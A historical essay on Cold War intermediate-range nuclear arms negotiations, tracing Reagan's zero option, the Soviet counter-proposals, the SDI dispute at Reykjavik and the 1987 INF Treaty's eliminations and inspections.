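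In his letter to Brandt, Brezhnev used the Soviet count to claim that accepting the zero option would leave the Soviet Union worse off than letting NATO deploy its missiles. On his own figures he was right. Without its 496 land-based missiles, the Soviet Union would have had 479 systems against NATO's 986, a Western lead of about two to one. If NATO had deployed all 572 missiles, replacing 108 Pershing 1s, it would have had 1,450 systems against the Soviet Union's 975, a lead of about 1.5 to one.

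However, the argument rests on the weak assumptions that the count is accurate and that every system matters equally. Soviet leaders plainly did not believe the second, since they spent years trying to stop the Pershing II in particular.

Brezhnev had a better argument about the older missiles. Western politicians who denied that a balance existed usually said the SS-20 had upset it. Brezhnev asked why, in that case, the United States also wanted the SS-4s and SS-5s scrapped, when nobody had complained of an imbalance while there were many more of them. The United States answered that its superior intercontinental forces had once made up for these missiles, but that it no longer had that superiority.

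### The Soviet counter-offers

Soviet leaders objected that Reagan's terms were lopsided, but their own terms were lopsided in the other direction.

The Soviets' simplest proposal was a freeze. Brezhnev had suggested a moratorium on new medium-range weapons in 1979 and did so again at the Communist Party congress in February 1981. He wanted it to last as long as the talks did. The Soviet Union would have kept the more than 200 SS-20s it had in 1981, and NATO would have deployed none of its planned missiles.

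On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying SS-20s in its European territory without waiting for an agreement. The freeze would lapse if the United States made "practical preparations" to deploy its missiles. He also promised to withdraw some missiles that year, which Gellner took to mean older ones. The White House called the freeze "neither unilateral nor a moratorium", because it depended on what NATO did and left the Soviet Union free to deploy SS-20s in Asia. In May Brezhnev extended the freeze to any site from which missiles could reach Western Europe.

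Brezhnev gave up little by freezing SS-20 deployment when he did. The Soviet Union had about 300 of the missiles by then, and some observers believed that it had never planned many more. Richard Burt of the State Department said in June that the number had reached 315 and that work was continuing on bases begun before the announcement. TASS replied that Burt knew he was lying. But Burt also said that the Soviet Union had started no new sites since March, so Brezhnev seems to have kept at least that part of the freeze. The total rose to 333 in early 1983 and 360 that November. Some of the later missiles may have gone to Asia, where the pledge allowed the Soviet Union to aim more of them at China.

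In February 1982 TASS had published a more ambitious plan. It first proposed what TASS called a real zero option, the removal of every medium-range and tactical nuclear weapon from Europe. If the West would not go that far, the plan called for each side to reduce its medium-range missiles and aircraft from about 1,000 to 600 by the end of 1985 and 300 by the end of 1990. Gellner thought that gradual reduction to an equal level might have given American negotiators something to work with.

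The effects would have been very unequal, though. The Soviet count included 253 British and French missiles and bombers, so the United States could have kept only 47 systems, and other terms in the plan barred it from using any of those places for the new missiles. The Soviet Union could have filled all 300 of its places with SS-20s, carrying 900 warheads. It could also have moved some weapons out of the area instead of destroying them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an official American history that is hostile to the Soviet position throughout, adds that the plan would have weakened NATO's conventional defences, because the aircraft it removed also carried ordinary bombs.

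Andropov made a more attractive offer on 21 December 1982. He proposed to reduce the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, to match the number of British and French missiles, and implied that the Soviet Union would also retire its SS-4s and SS-5s. In return, NATO would deploy none of its new missiles.

By Talbott's figures, this proposal would have removed 88 SS-20s and 280 older missiles, with 544 warheads in all, about as many as the 572 the United States would have cancelled. But the Soviet Union would have kept 486 warheads on its remaining SS-20s, while the United States would have had none on missiles of this kind in Europe. Reagan's offer covered the older missiles and all 333 SS-20s that the Soviet Union had by then. The Soviet Union would have given up about 1,280 warheads, more than twice the American number, and both sides would have been left with none.

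So the two leaders were using different standards of fairness. Andropov compared what each side would give up, while Reagan compared what each side would have left. Andropov could say that his terms met both standards, since the remaining SS-20s would match the British and French missiles in number. But by Gellner's figures, the 162 British and French missiles carried about 290 warheads, while 162 SS-20s would carry 486.

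Talbott raised other doubts. The SS-4s and SS-5s were overdue for scrapping anyway, and the Soviet Union might have deployed surplus SS-20s to negotiate them away later. Andropov had also not said whether he would destroy the extra SS-20s or just move them east of the Urals, from where trains could bring them back within range in a day. In August 1983 he promised to destroy them, but according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union would have destroyed only one missile for each surplus launcher and could have kept stockpiling new ones.

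### The walk in the woods

The most serious attempt at a compromise came in July 1982 from the two chief negotiators. Paul Nitze thought the Soviet Union would never accept zero, and he feared that protests would stop the deployment before the talks produced anything. He drafted a package without clearing it with the White House or the State Department. On 17 July he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk outside Geneva. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes how they sat on a pile of felled trees while Kvitsinsky read Nitze's papers. One listed Nitze's assumptions, including that Moscow would refuse zero, and another set out fifteen elements of a possible deal.

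The United States would cancel all 108 Pershing IIs but deploy a limited number of cruise missiles. It could also have converted some older Pershings to an improved version that could not reach the Soviet Union from West Germany. In return, the Soviet Union would make deep cuts in its SS-20s and keep the rest. Thomas Graham of the arms control agency, who served on Nitze's delegation, described the terms in an interview published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. He recalled that the numbers of SS-20s and cruise missiles would have been equal and that British and French weapons would not have counted. He could not remember the number but thought it might have been the full 464 cruise missiles. If the limit applied to missiles, it cannot have been 464, because the Soviet Union had only about 315 SS-20s and would not have had to scrap any.

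As under the zero option, the Soviet Union would have given up deployed missiles and the United States planned ones, but each side would have kept part of its force. The Pershing II was useful for the United States to trade because it probably mattered more to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared it more than the other new weapons, while American planners could already hit the same targets with intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. The cruise missiles that NATO would have kept were slower, which gave Soviet air defences some chance to react.

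The trade still carried more risk for NATO. The Soviet Union would have kept SS-20s it had already deployed, while the United States would have kept only the right to deploy cruise missiles that European parliaments might still refuse.

Both governments turned the package down. Graham remembered that the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured it at first and that Reagan was inclined to like it. He said that Richard Perle, who had been out of town, came back and asked Weinberger to call for another meeting, where Weinberger attacked the deal and Reagan rejected it. Graham told this story almost twenty years later and got some details wrong, including the number of warheads on a Pershing II. But Talbott also reported, in early 1983, that Perle opposed the deal and that Weinberger persuaded Reagan to keep the missile.

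Other officials had different objections. Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, warned that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation" and might have undercut the zero option by showing Moscow that the United States would settle for less. Peter Swiers, who was sent to tell Nitze that the State Department would not support him, thought any limit above zero would be too hard to verify. He also worried that the United States would abandon its allies after persuading them to commit to zero, as Carter had abandoned Schmidt over the neutron bomb. Schmidt had reluctantly supported the weapon before Carter changed his mind.

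Talbott reported that the Kremlin rejected the deal too, probably because it expected to prevent any American deployment if it waited. Graham remembered only that neither negotiator mentioned the deal when the talks resumed. If Talbott was right, the lopsidedness of the zero option was not the only obstacle, because Soviet leaders also turned down a deal that would have let them keep some SS-20s and be rid of the Pershing II, betting that the protests would get them more.

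### The interim offer, deployment and the walkout

By early 1983 the American position was becoming hard to sustain in Europe. Thatcher told Parliament that if zero proved impossible, "we must achieve balanced numbers". Many French military analysts preferred a small American deployment to zero, because the Soviet Union would then expect at least some retaliation if it attacked. In January TASS had dismissed talk of an interim solution as "absolutely unacceptable". But on 18 March Reagan wrote in his diary that Nitze should offer one while still calling zero the ultimate goal, and about two weeks later he announced the interim offer.

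The United States offered to reduce its planned deployment if the Soviet Union reduced its warheads on intermediate-range missiles to the same number worldwide. American negotiators said they would consider any number up to 572. When the Soviet side would not name one, the Americans suggested several levels between 50 and 450. This offer was close to the flexible ceiling the State Department had wanted in 1981.

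At the Politburo meeting in May, Andropov suggested merging the European talks with those on intercontinental weapons, which Gromyko thought would "give us a break". Ustinov proposed offering a 50 per cent cut in nuclear weapons that would include British and French ones. Nikolai Tikhonov, the prime minister, objected that Britain and France would never agree, and Ustinov answered that in that case the proposal would "sound all over the world". Like some of Reagan's advisers in 1981, he saw a use for an offer that the other side would refuse.

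The two sides' numbers nevertheless moved closer. In October Andropov offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to about 140, with 420 warheads, equal to the Soviet count of British and French warheads. On 15 November the United States proposed a worldwide limit of 420 warheads for each side, choosing the number to match Andropov's.

The two governments had found a number of Soviet warheads in Europe that both could discuss, but they still disagreed on whether NATO should have any American missiles to match them. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have kept 140 of its 360 SS-20s nationwide, and the United States would have deployed 420 of its 572 missiles. Andropov's proposal would have let the Soviet Union keep 140 SS-20s in Europe and more in Asia, while the United States deployed none of its missiles.

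A last private contact ran into the same problem. At dinner on 26 October, Kvitsinsky told Nitze that Andropov would still reduce the SS-20s if the United States considered "equal reductions". Subtracting 572 warheads from each side would have eliminated the planned American force and left the Soviet Union with several hundred. Soviet officials then leaked word that the proposal had come from Nitze, who lost all respect for Kvitsinsky.

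The first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983. The West German parliament approved the Pershing II deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Nitze said in a statement that the deployment schedule had never been a secret and that the number of SS-20s had risen from 140 to 360 since NATO's decision in 1979.

The Soviet government carried out its threat to respond to deployment by ending its moratorium on new SS-20 bases in the western Soviet Union, stationing shorter-range SS-12 missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sending missile submarines closer to the American coast. NATO's missiles arrived slowly. At the end of 1984 the alliance had 54 Pershing IIs and 48 cruise missiles ready for use, while the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20s.

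## The Soviet attempt to buy out American missile defence, 1985–1986

By 1985 the two governments were negotiating again, and the Soviet Union offered to scrap deployed missiles if the United States gave up a missile defence that was still at the research stage. Soviet leaders were proposing the kind of trade they had objected to in 1981, of deployed weapons for planned ones, although the United States would also have had to scrap much of its own arsenal.

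### Missile defence as a research programme

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on television on 23 March 1983. He wanted a system that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. Both countries relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack, and Reagan disliked an arrangement that depended on killing civilians. He hoped that once both countries had defences, nuclear missiles would be useless and both could scrap them. He repeatedly offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union.

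Few of Reagan's advisers agreed. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig as secretary of state, learned of the plan two days before the speech. Beth Fischer writes, in her chapter of the book by Gassert and colleagues, that Shultz and other officials argued that the technology did not exist and that the plan would cost far too much and divide the alliance. Weinberger was the only senior adviser who supported SDI enthusiastically. Some others later decided that it would make a good bargaining chip, but Reagan never saw it as one.

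SDI had not got far by late 1986. White House staff described it, in talking points quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, as a programme to show by the early 1990s that effective defences were feasible. The most promising designs would attack missiles in layers, as they rose, coasted through space and came down. SDI had no known range, planned number or deployment date, all of which the Pershing II had when Reagan offered to cancel it in 1981.

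The Soviet Union also had a legal argument against SDI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred almost all defences against long-range missiles, allowing each country 100 ground-based interceptors. Either country could withdraw at six months' notice. On the usual, narrow reading, the treaty also banned tests of defences in space. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that a broader reading allowed such tests if the defences used new technology. Many NATO allies objected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Shultz then said that the United States considered the broad reading justified but would keep to the narrow one, which left enough room for the tests it had planned.

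### From half the arsenal to all of it

In September 1985 Soviet negotiators proposed that both countries halve their strategic weapons, the missiles and bombers that each could use against the other's territory. Each would keep no more than 6,000 warheads and bombs. In return, both would give up "space strike arms", the Soviet term for weapons such as SDI.

The Soviet Union defined a strategic weapon as any system able to reach the other side's territory, which included American aircraft based in Europe but left out the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Arms Control Support Group's *Responding to Gorbachev's January Proposals* (1986), a paper by American officials, listed this definition among the terms that Moscow knew the United States would reject.

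Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, went much further in a letter to Reagan on 14 January 1986, proposing to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. He announced the plan publicly the next day.

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| First, lasting 5 to 8 years | The two countries halve their strategic weapons, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, stop nuclear tests and give up space weapons |
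| Second, starting by 1990 | Britain, France and China freeze their arsenals; all nuclear powers scrap tactical weapons and stop testing; other industrial countries join the ban on space weapons |
| Third, starting by 1995 | All countries scrap their remaining nuclear weapons |

The plan came from the Soviet general staff, whose chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had officers working on it in secret from the spring of 1985. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, later compared the Soviet drafters to the Americans who wrote the zero option. He said the drafters saw almost no chance that the United States would accept, but expected the offer to win propaganda points and a strong negotiating position. The National Security Archive (2016) relays his account, along with a Soviet general's recollection that Akhromeyev thought the Soviet Union would benefit fully from its advantage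 in conventional forces if the Americans did accept.

Gorbachev had other reasons for adopting the plan. Grachev says that Gorbachev thought Reagan might accept it, and that he used it to trap his own generals into supporting deep cuts. These are later recollections, but a diary entry from the time supports them. Three days after the announcement, Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race no matter what. Chernyaev later came to think that the plan had been mainly propaganda by the military.

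Reagan's advisers were divided, much as they had been in 1981. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, told Reagan that Gorbachev was using his own vision of a nuclear-free world "as bait to stop SDI". Weinberger agreed and wanted to concede nothing, while Shultz wanted to answer with an American plan. Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000 to eliminate nuclear weapons, but in his reply to Gorbachev on 22 February he took up only the part of the proposal about intermediate-range missiles.

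The Arms Control Support Group also worried that the offer could do damage even if nobody accepted it. If nuclear weapons might be gone in a few years, Britain would find it harder to justify paying for the Trident missile, and the United States for the MX. Neither country had deployed its missile yet. A country can sometimes get an opponent's planned weapon cancelled just by making a treaty look likely, because the opponent's legislature may then stop paying for it.

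### Reykjavik, October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first morning Gorbachev proposed halving strategic weapons and removing all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Both countries would also promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years, and until then would test the space-based parts of missile defences only in laboratories. Moscow had previously asked for more. In January its negotiators had wanted to ban even research on space weapons, and before the summit they had proposed a 15-year promise.

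That afternoon Gorbachev gave Reagan a sheet of data on both arsenals and suggested halving every category, including the heavy Soviet missiles that worried the Americans most. Reagan said the Soviet Union would still have more, but called the idea interesting. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he had already accepted a Soviet ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers. Experts worked through the night and agreed on the outline of a 50 per cent cut.

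The next morning the two leaders settled most of the dispute over intermediate-range missiles. Neither side would keep any in Europe, but the Soviet Union could keep 100 warheads in Asia and the United States 100 on its own territory. British and French weapons would not count. The Soviet Union would have kept only 33 of its at least 396 SS-20s, whereas Andropov had wanted 140 in Europe alone.

Gorbachev then said it was the Americans' turn to make a concession, and asked for the ten-year promise. Reagan asked "what the Hell" the ABM Treaty was defending, since it left both populations with no protection except the threat of revenge. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that morning records that Gorbachev insisted his proposals were a package and Reagan replied that they should not be linked. At the start of the year, Soviet negotiators had still been willing to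 discuss a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

The leaders held another, unplanned meeting that afternoon and exchanged drafts. By the last session they had agreed on much of the text.

| Issue | Final American draft | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Work on defences in those years | Whatever the treaty permits | Space-based parts only in laboratories |
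| First five years | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| Next five years | Scrap all ballistic missiles | Scrap all strategic weapons |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both |

The American draft would have let both countries keep their bombers. When Gorbachev objected, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz answered, "Let's do it." The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the afternoon contains this exchange, and the Soviet record is much the same.

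They then returned to whether to confine SDI research to the laboratory. When Reagan first read out the American draft, Gorbachev had asked whether it left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan had said that it did. Reagan now argued that researchers eventually have to test what they have built outdoors. Gorbachev offered to allow mock-ups and prototypes if they stayed indoors, but Reagan said he could not give in. He had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and said his critics on the right were already "kicking his brains out". He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour.

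Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy more American grain, but if he let the United States test SDI in space while the Soviet Union was destroying its missiles, people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan complained that they were losing a historic agreement over one word. Gorbachev answered that it was "a matter of principle", according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record. He said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

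Gorbachev may not have been free to drop the condition. The Politburo had passed a resolution approving his negotiating points, and according to a study published by Hoover Press, he probably could not go beyond them.

Reagan may not have needed to refuse. Fischer thinks SDI would have stayed in the laboratory for another twenty years anyway, and Shultz later said that accepting the limit would have been like giving Gorbachev "the sleeves from our vest". If they are right, Reagan turned down huge cuts to protect tests that nobody was ready to carry out. But he could not be sure of that in 1986, and Soviet negotiators might have interpreted the limit very strictly. Nitze recalled that Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had seemed to want a ban on all work outside laboratories.

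### Why SDI mattered so much to Moscow

In return for giving up thousands of warheads, Gorbachev would have received both limits on SDI and an equal percentage cut in American strategic weapons. His own concessions were to stop asking that British and French weapons be counted, to offer to halve the heavy missiles and to accept very deep cuts in the SS-20s. These were still large concessions for limits on a research programme. Moscow had also seen some value in stopping the Pershing II, but Andropov's 1982 offer would have let the Soviet Union keep 162 SS-20s.

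Soviet leaders said they feared that the United States would use SDI to attack targets on the ground, or would strike first and use its defences to stop the surviving Soviet missiles. The second fear was more plausible, and deep cuts would have made it worse. A defence that could stop a few hundred warheads would have made little difference against the roughly 9,000 on Soviet long-range missiles, but much more against a fraction of that number. So Gorbachev had good reason to want firmer limits on defences while both sides were disarming. Reagan answered that there would be no missiles left to stop by the time anyone could deploy a defence, but this was reassuring only if the cuts reached zero on schedule.

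But many Soviet experts did not believe SDI would work. The Soviet Union had considered a similar programme in the late 1970s, so its scientists knew how hard the problem was. According to Fischer, they told the Kremlin not to spend money on matching SDI, because cheap countermeasures could overwhelm it if the Americans ever built it. In Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI was "not of military concern" and that the Soviet Union would respond asymmetrically, rather than by building its own defence.

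Gorbachev had an obvious reason to play down his fears in front of Reagan, and historians disagree about when Soviet leaders stopped being afraid. Fischer thinks their concern had faded as scientists studied the problem, and that by 1985 some officials suspected that SDI was a trick to make them waste money. They were partly right. An American defence secretary confirmed in 1993 that the Pentagon had run a programme to mislead Moscow about SDI. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in another chapter of the same book, date the change to early 1987. In March 1986 Gorbachev had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI", but they write that he took almost a year to follow his own advice. The scientists probably lost their fear well before the politicians did.

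If countermeasures were cheap, their cost alone cannot explain why SDI mattered so much. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and Soviet conservatives were using SDI as a reason to resist cuts, so even a system that never worked could make it harder for him to reduce the military budget. At Reykjavik he said his real difficulty was persuading his people and allies to disarm while the United States was destroying the ABM Treaty. Fischer thinks he chose diplomatic pressure because it was the cheapest way to counter SDI.

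The treaty also made SDI different from the missiles of 1981. No agreement had prevented the United States from deploying the Pershing II, so Moscow had to offer something for a new American promise. On SDI, Moscow could say it was only asking the United States to keep a promise it had already made. Shultz replied, with some justification, that confining research to laboratories would change the treaty, which did not ban all outdoor research. The Americans also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Still, Gorbachev was trying to protect an existing restriction, and he could reasonably expect to lose something if it went.

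Propaganda was also a motive. If Reagan refused, Moscow could blame SDI for the failure to disarm, just as some American officials had hoped in 1981 to blame Moscow for refusing the zero option. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* noted that Gorbachev said publicly after the summit that he had never asked Reagan to end the programme. But propaganda does not explain why Gorbachev made such specific concessions on the SS-20s, which American negotiators could hold him to later.

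Soviet leaders had also hoped that European protests would stop the Pershing II without Soviet concessions. The United States could continue SDI research without anyone else's permission, and the president was its strongest supporter.

Reagan's support for SDI made it a poor bargaining chip. In talking points written two days after the summit, White House staff called SDI the "necessary lever" that had brought Moscow to discuss deep cuts. Moscow made concessions in the hope of limiting SDI, but on a condition Reagan would not accept. Until Gorbachev stopped linking intermediate-range missiles to SDI in February 1987, the two countries could not finalize even the parts they had agreed on.

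The word "laboratory" might have been negotiable. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, later met Nitze and suggested replacing it with a numerical threshold. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on their meeting gives lasers as an example. Research below the threshold could have continued, and the two governments could have negotiated over the number.

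## Why Moscow accepted zero in 1987

Four months after Reykjavik, Gorbachev still refused to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles unless the United States also accepted limits on SDI. Reagan called this linkage "a major step backward" in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a presidential order later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Negotiators held a special session in Geneva in December 1986, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that the Soviets would not discuss the missiles in any detail.

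In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. Marshal Akhromeyev told them that any agreement still had to come as a package. They answered that a package would not succeed and that the two governments should settle each subject separately.

In a long memorandum on 25 February 1987, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to make Washington a new offer. The National Security Archive's document collection *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises his argument, which rested on American politics rather than on Soviet security or SDI. Yakovlev reasoned that the American right was strong, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan, and less than two years of his presidency remained, so Gorbachev had to act soon if he wanted any agreement with him.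 Moscow was also about to resume nuclear tests after a moratorium, and Yakovlev thought a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

### Untying the package

The Politburo met the next day, 26 February, the date of the first new test. Its discussion, which appears in translation in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, often strayed from the subject. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package to get a partial agreement, though he called this "a step backwards". Yegor Ligachev, who later criticised the treaty, was enthusiastic. He said that agreeing to cut the missiles at once would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences.

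Gorbachev liked the idea, but when Ligachev asked what they would lose by it, he answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." Later he asked whether they could "sell" the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, where Soviet troops had been fighting since 1979. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, told him this would not work.

So Gorbachev was treating the SS-20 as a bargaining chip. He had failed to trade it for limits on SDI at Reykjavik, and Dobrynin had ruled out a trade over Afghanistan, but Gorbachev could still trade it for the removal of the Pershing II. He told his colleagues that Western Europe would not agree to remove the Pershings unless Moscow made a large gesture.

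Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, reminded the meeting of the British and French missiles, which Soviet negotiators had spent years trying to include in the count. Gorbachev told him that he was losing the political perspective, and said, "There will be no war with Britain or France. It is not possible."

Gorbachev ended the discussion by deciding to negotiate intermediate-range missiles separately from other arms issues. He suggested announcing this in mid-March, but did so on 28 February, two days after the discussion. He said the Soviet Union would sign a separate agreement to remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe within five years. Each side could still keep 100 warheads outside Europe, as the two leaders had agreed at Reykjavik. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted this as at least the fourth time since March 1985 that Moscow had linked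 these missiles to other subjects or separated them again, but this time the separation lasted.

### The shorter-range missiles

The announcement left out missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had two types, the SS-12 and the newer SS-23, while the United States had none deployed. American officials worried that Moscow could scrap its SS-20s and then aim more of these missiles at many of the same targets. At Reykjavik Gorbachev had offered to freeze them only if the United States stayed at zero, but the United States wanted the right to build up to the Soviet level. As in the larger dispute of 1981, only the Soviet side already had the missiles in question.

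When Shultz went to Moscow in April, Shevardnadze and then Gorbachev agreed in principle that the treaty would cover shorter-range missiles. (In the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's more guarded account, they accepted a mention of them in the treaty and offered separate talks on the details.) Shultz insisted that the United States must have the right to match whatever the Soviet Union kept, and that if the treaty left out the SS-23, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev complained repeatedly that the Americans were squeezing him for concessions and not treating his country as a great power, to which Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you."

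At the same meeting Gorbachev said for the first time that he could accept zero worldwide for both classes of missile. Shultz had no instructions on this and did not take it up. Two days later Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted "to keep 100 units" and opposed a worldwide zero. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American officials had said during the same visit that they still preferred a worldwide zero for intermediate-range missiles. Each government seems to have thought the other wanted to keep the last 100 warheads.

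NATO took two months to settle its position, and on 12 June its foreign ministers backed the removal of all American and Soviet shorter-range missiles everywhere. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had alarmed Soviet officials by proposing to convert Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version, the Pershing 1b, and give them to West Germany. At a lunch in Geneva on 17 June, General Nikolai Chervov told the chief American negotiator on these missiles that he would take home a proposal for zero in both classes if the United States promised to destroy its missiles rather than convert them. After consulting Washington, the negotiator gave him an encouraging answer.

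Gorbachev presented the plan to the Politburo on 9 July. He knew his generals disliked the unequal numbers, but argued that even disproportionate cuts made sense if the aim was to "clear Europe from nuclear weapons". He added that giving up the SS-23 would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing 1bs in West Germany. He may have meant the older Pershing 1as that the West German air force already had, since the 1b was only a proposal.

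Gorbachev made the offer public on 22 July in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks* called it a surprise, because American officials had been complaining that Moscow had lost interest in a quick treaty. The West German Pershing 1as were the last large obstacle. The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons, so on 26 August Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would scrap them on its own authority once the two superpowers had scrapped theirs. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had privately asked Kohl to do this.

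### The SS-23 and the Soviet generals

The SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka, was new and highly mobile, and the officers who had it were proud of it. They had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, so they said it did not belong in the negotiation. Sokolov and Akhromeyev opposed giving it up.

Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how Gorbachev and Shevardnadze bypassed the Soviet military. Akhromeyev normally attended talks on these missiles, but on 14 April Gorbachev brought him into the meeting with Shultz only after they had discussed the shorter-range missiles and moved on to strategic weapons. Nobody told him about the SS-23, and the next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had sat through the whole meeting and agreed. Shevardnadze repeated that version in his memoirs,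 but the transcripts contradict it.

Sokolov called the decision a "state crime" in the Central Committee building. Then, in late May, Mathias Rust, an amateur West German pilot, flew a single-engine Cessna through hundreds of miles of Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove Sokolov and several other senior officers who opposed his policies. Officers who kept objecting were threatened with party discipline. According to Akhromeyev, they gave in only a week before the summit where Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

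The generals' argument about range was weaker than it looked. On 16 October 1987 the committee that ran Soviet arms control policy received a paper that put the SS-23's "factual" capability at up to 600 kilometres in a modified version. The drafters advised against telling the Americans and wanted to keep describing it as a 400-kilometre missile. They also suggested lowering the treaty's minimum range to 400 kilometres, but it stayed at 500. They reasoned that Moscow had already given up the SS-23 and that the change would cover a planned American missile, the Lance-2.

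The officers had a stronger case when they complained about how Gorbachev had made the decision and what he had received for it. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of these missiles, at considerable expense, while the United States had nothing comparable in service to destroy.

### What the two sides destroyed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles it covered.

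| Class | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889, including all SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s | 677 Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s | 169 Pershing 1as |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The totals come from the National Security Archive. The SS-12 figure is the total of 957 shorter-range Soviet missiles minus the SS-23s. The Soviet Union destroyed exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States, and shorter-range missiles accounted for 788 of the difference. In the intermediate-range class, which Reagan's original offer covered, the Soviet Union destroyed only about 1.3 missiles for every American one. The ratio was higher in warheads because each SS-20 carried three.

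The treaty did not require either side to destroy its nuclear warheads. Technicians removed the nuclear device and the guidance system, then blew up, burned or crushed the rest of the missile. American negotiators had preferred this because they thought it would be very hard to check that the other side had destroyed its warheads. Each side could also get rid of up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them.

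The timetable for eliminating the missiles had to account for the Soviet Union having more of them. American negotiators at first wanted the Soviet Union to come down to the American level before the United States destroyed anything, while Soviet negotiators wanted both sides to cut by equal percentages from the start. As a compromise, both sides would begin at once, reach equal levels after 29 months, and eliminate all intermediate-range missiles within three years. They had to eliminate shorter-range missiles within 18 months.

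The Soviet position changed most on inspection. In March 1987 Moscow announced that it would accept inspections anytime, anywhere. The National Security Archive says that Soviet officials were willing to go further than the Americans. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says that Soviet officials boasted in public about their strict proposals while their negotiators in Geneva could not explain them. But the United States did drop its demand to inspect any suspicious location, after its officials considered, from July on, what Soviet inspectors might see at secret American sites and private factories.

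The remaining verification measures still went far beyond satellite monitoring. Inspectors visited declared bases and watched the destruction of missiles. The first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, so American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the factory in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The United States could also ask the Soviet army up to six times a year to open the sliding roofs of its SS-25 garages and bring out the missiles so that American satellites could see them.

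### The price in 1981 and in 1987

On almost every point the Soviet Union accepted worse terms in 1987 than Brezhnev had refused in 1981.

| Term | Reagan's offer, 1981 | The treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20s in service | about 250, all to go | at least 396 by early 1985, all to go |
| SS-12s and SS-23s | limits | all to go |
| Soviet missiles in Asia | included | included |
| British and French forces | excluded | excluded |
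| American intermediate-range missiles | 572, all planned | 677, all built |
| Inspection | details left for later | inspectors at bases and factories |

(The treaty also counted missiles in storage, which is one reason why the American number exceeds 572.)

If Brezhnev had accepted the zero option, he would have scrapped fewer SS-20s, kept his shorter-range missiles and prevented the United States from stationing any Pershing IIs in West Germany. Gorbachev gave up more in 1987 to get the same result, a Europe without American intermediate-range missiles. In the years in between, the Soviet Union had its SS-20s but faced Pershing IIs that could reach its territory.

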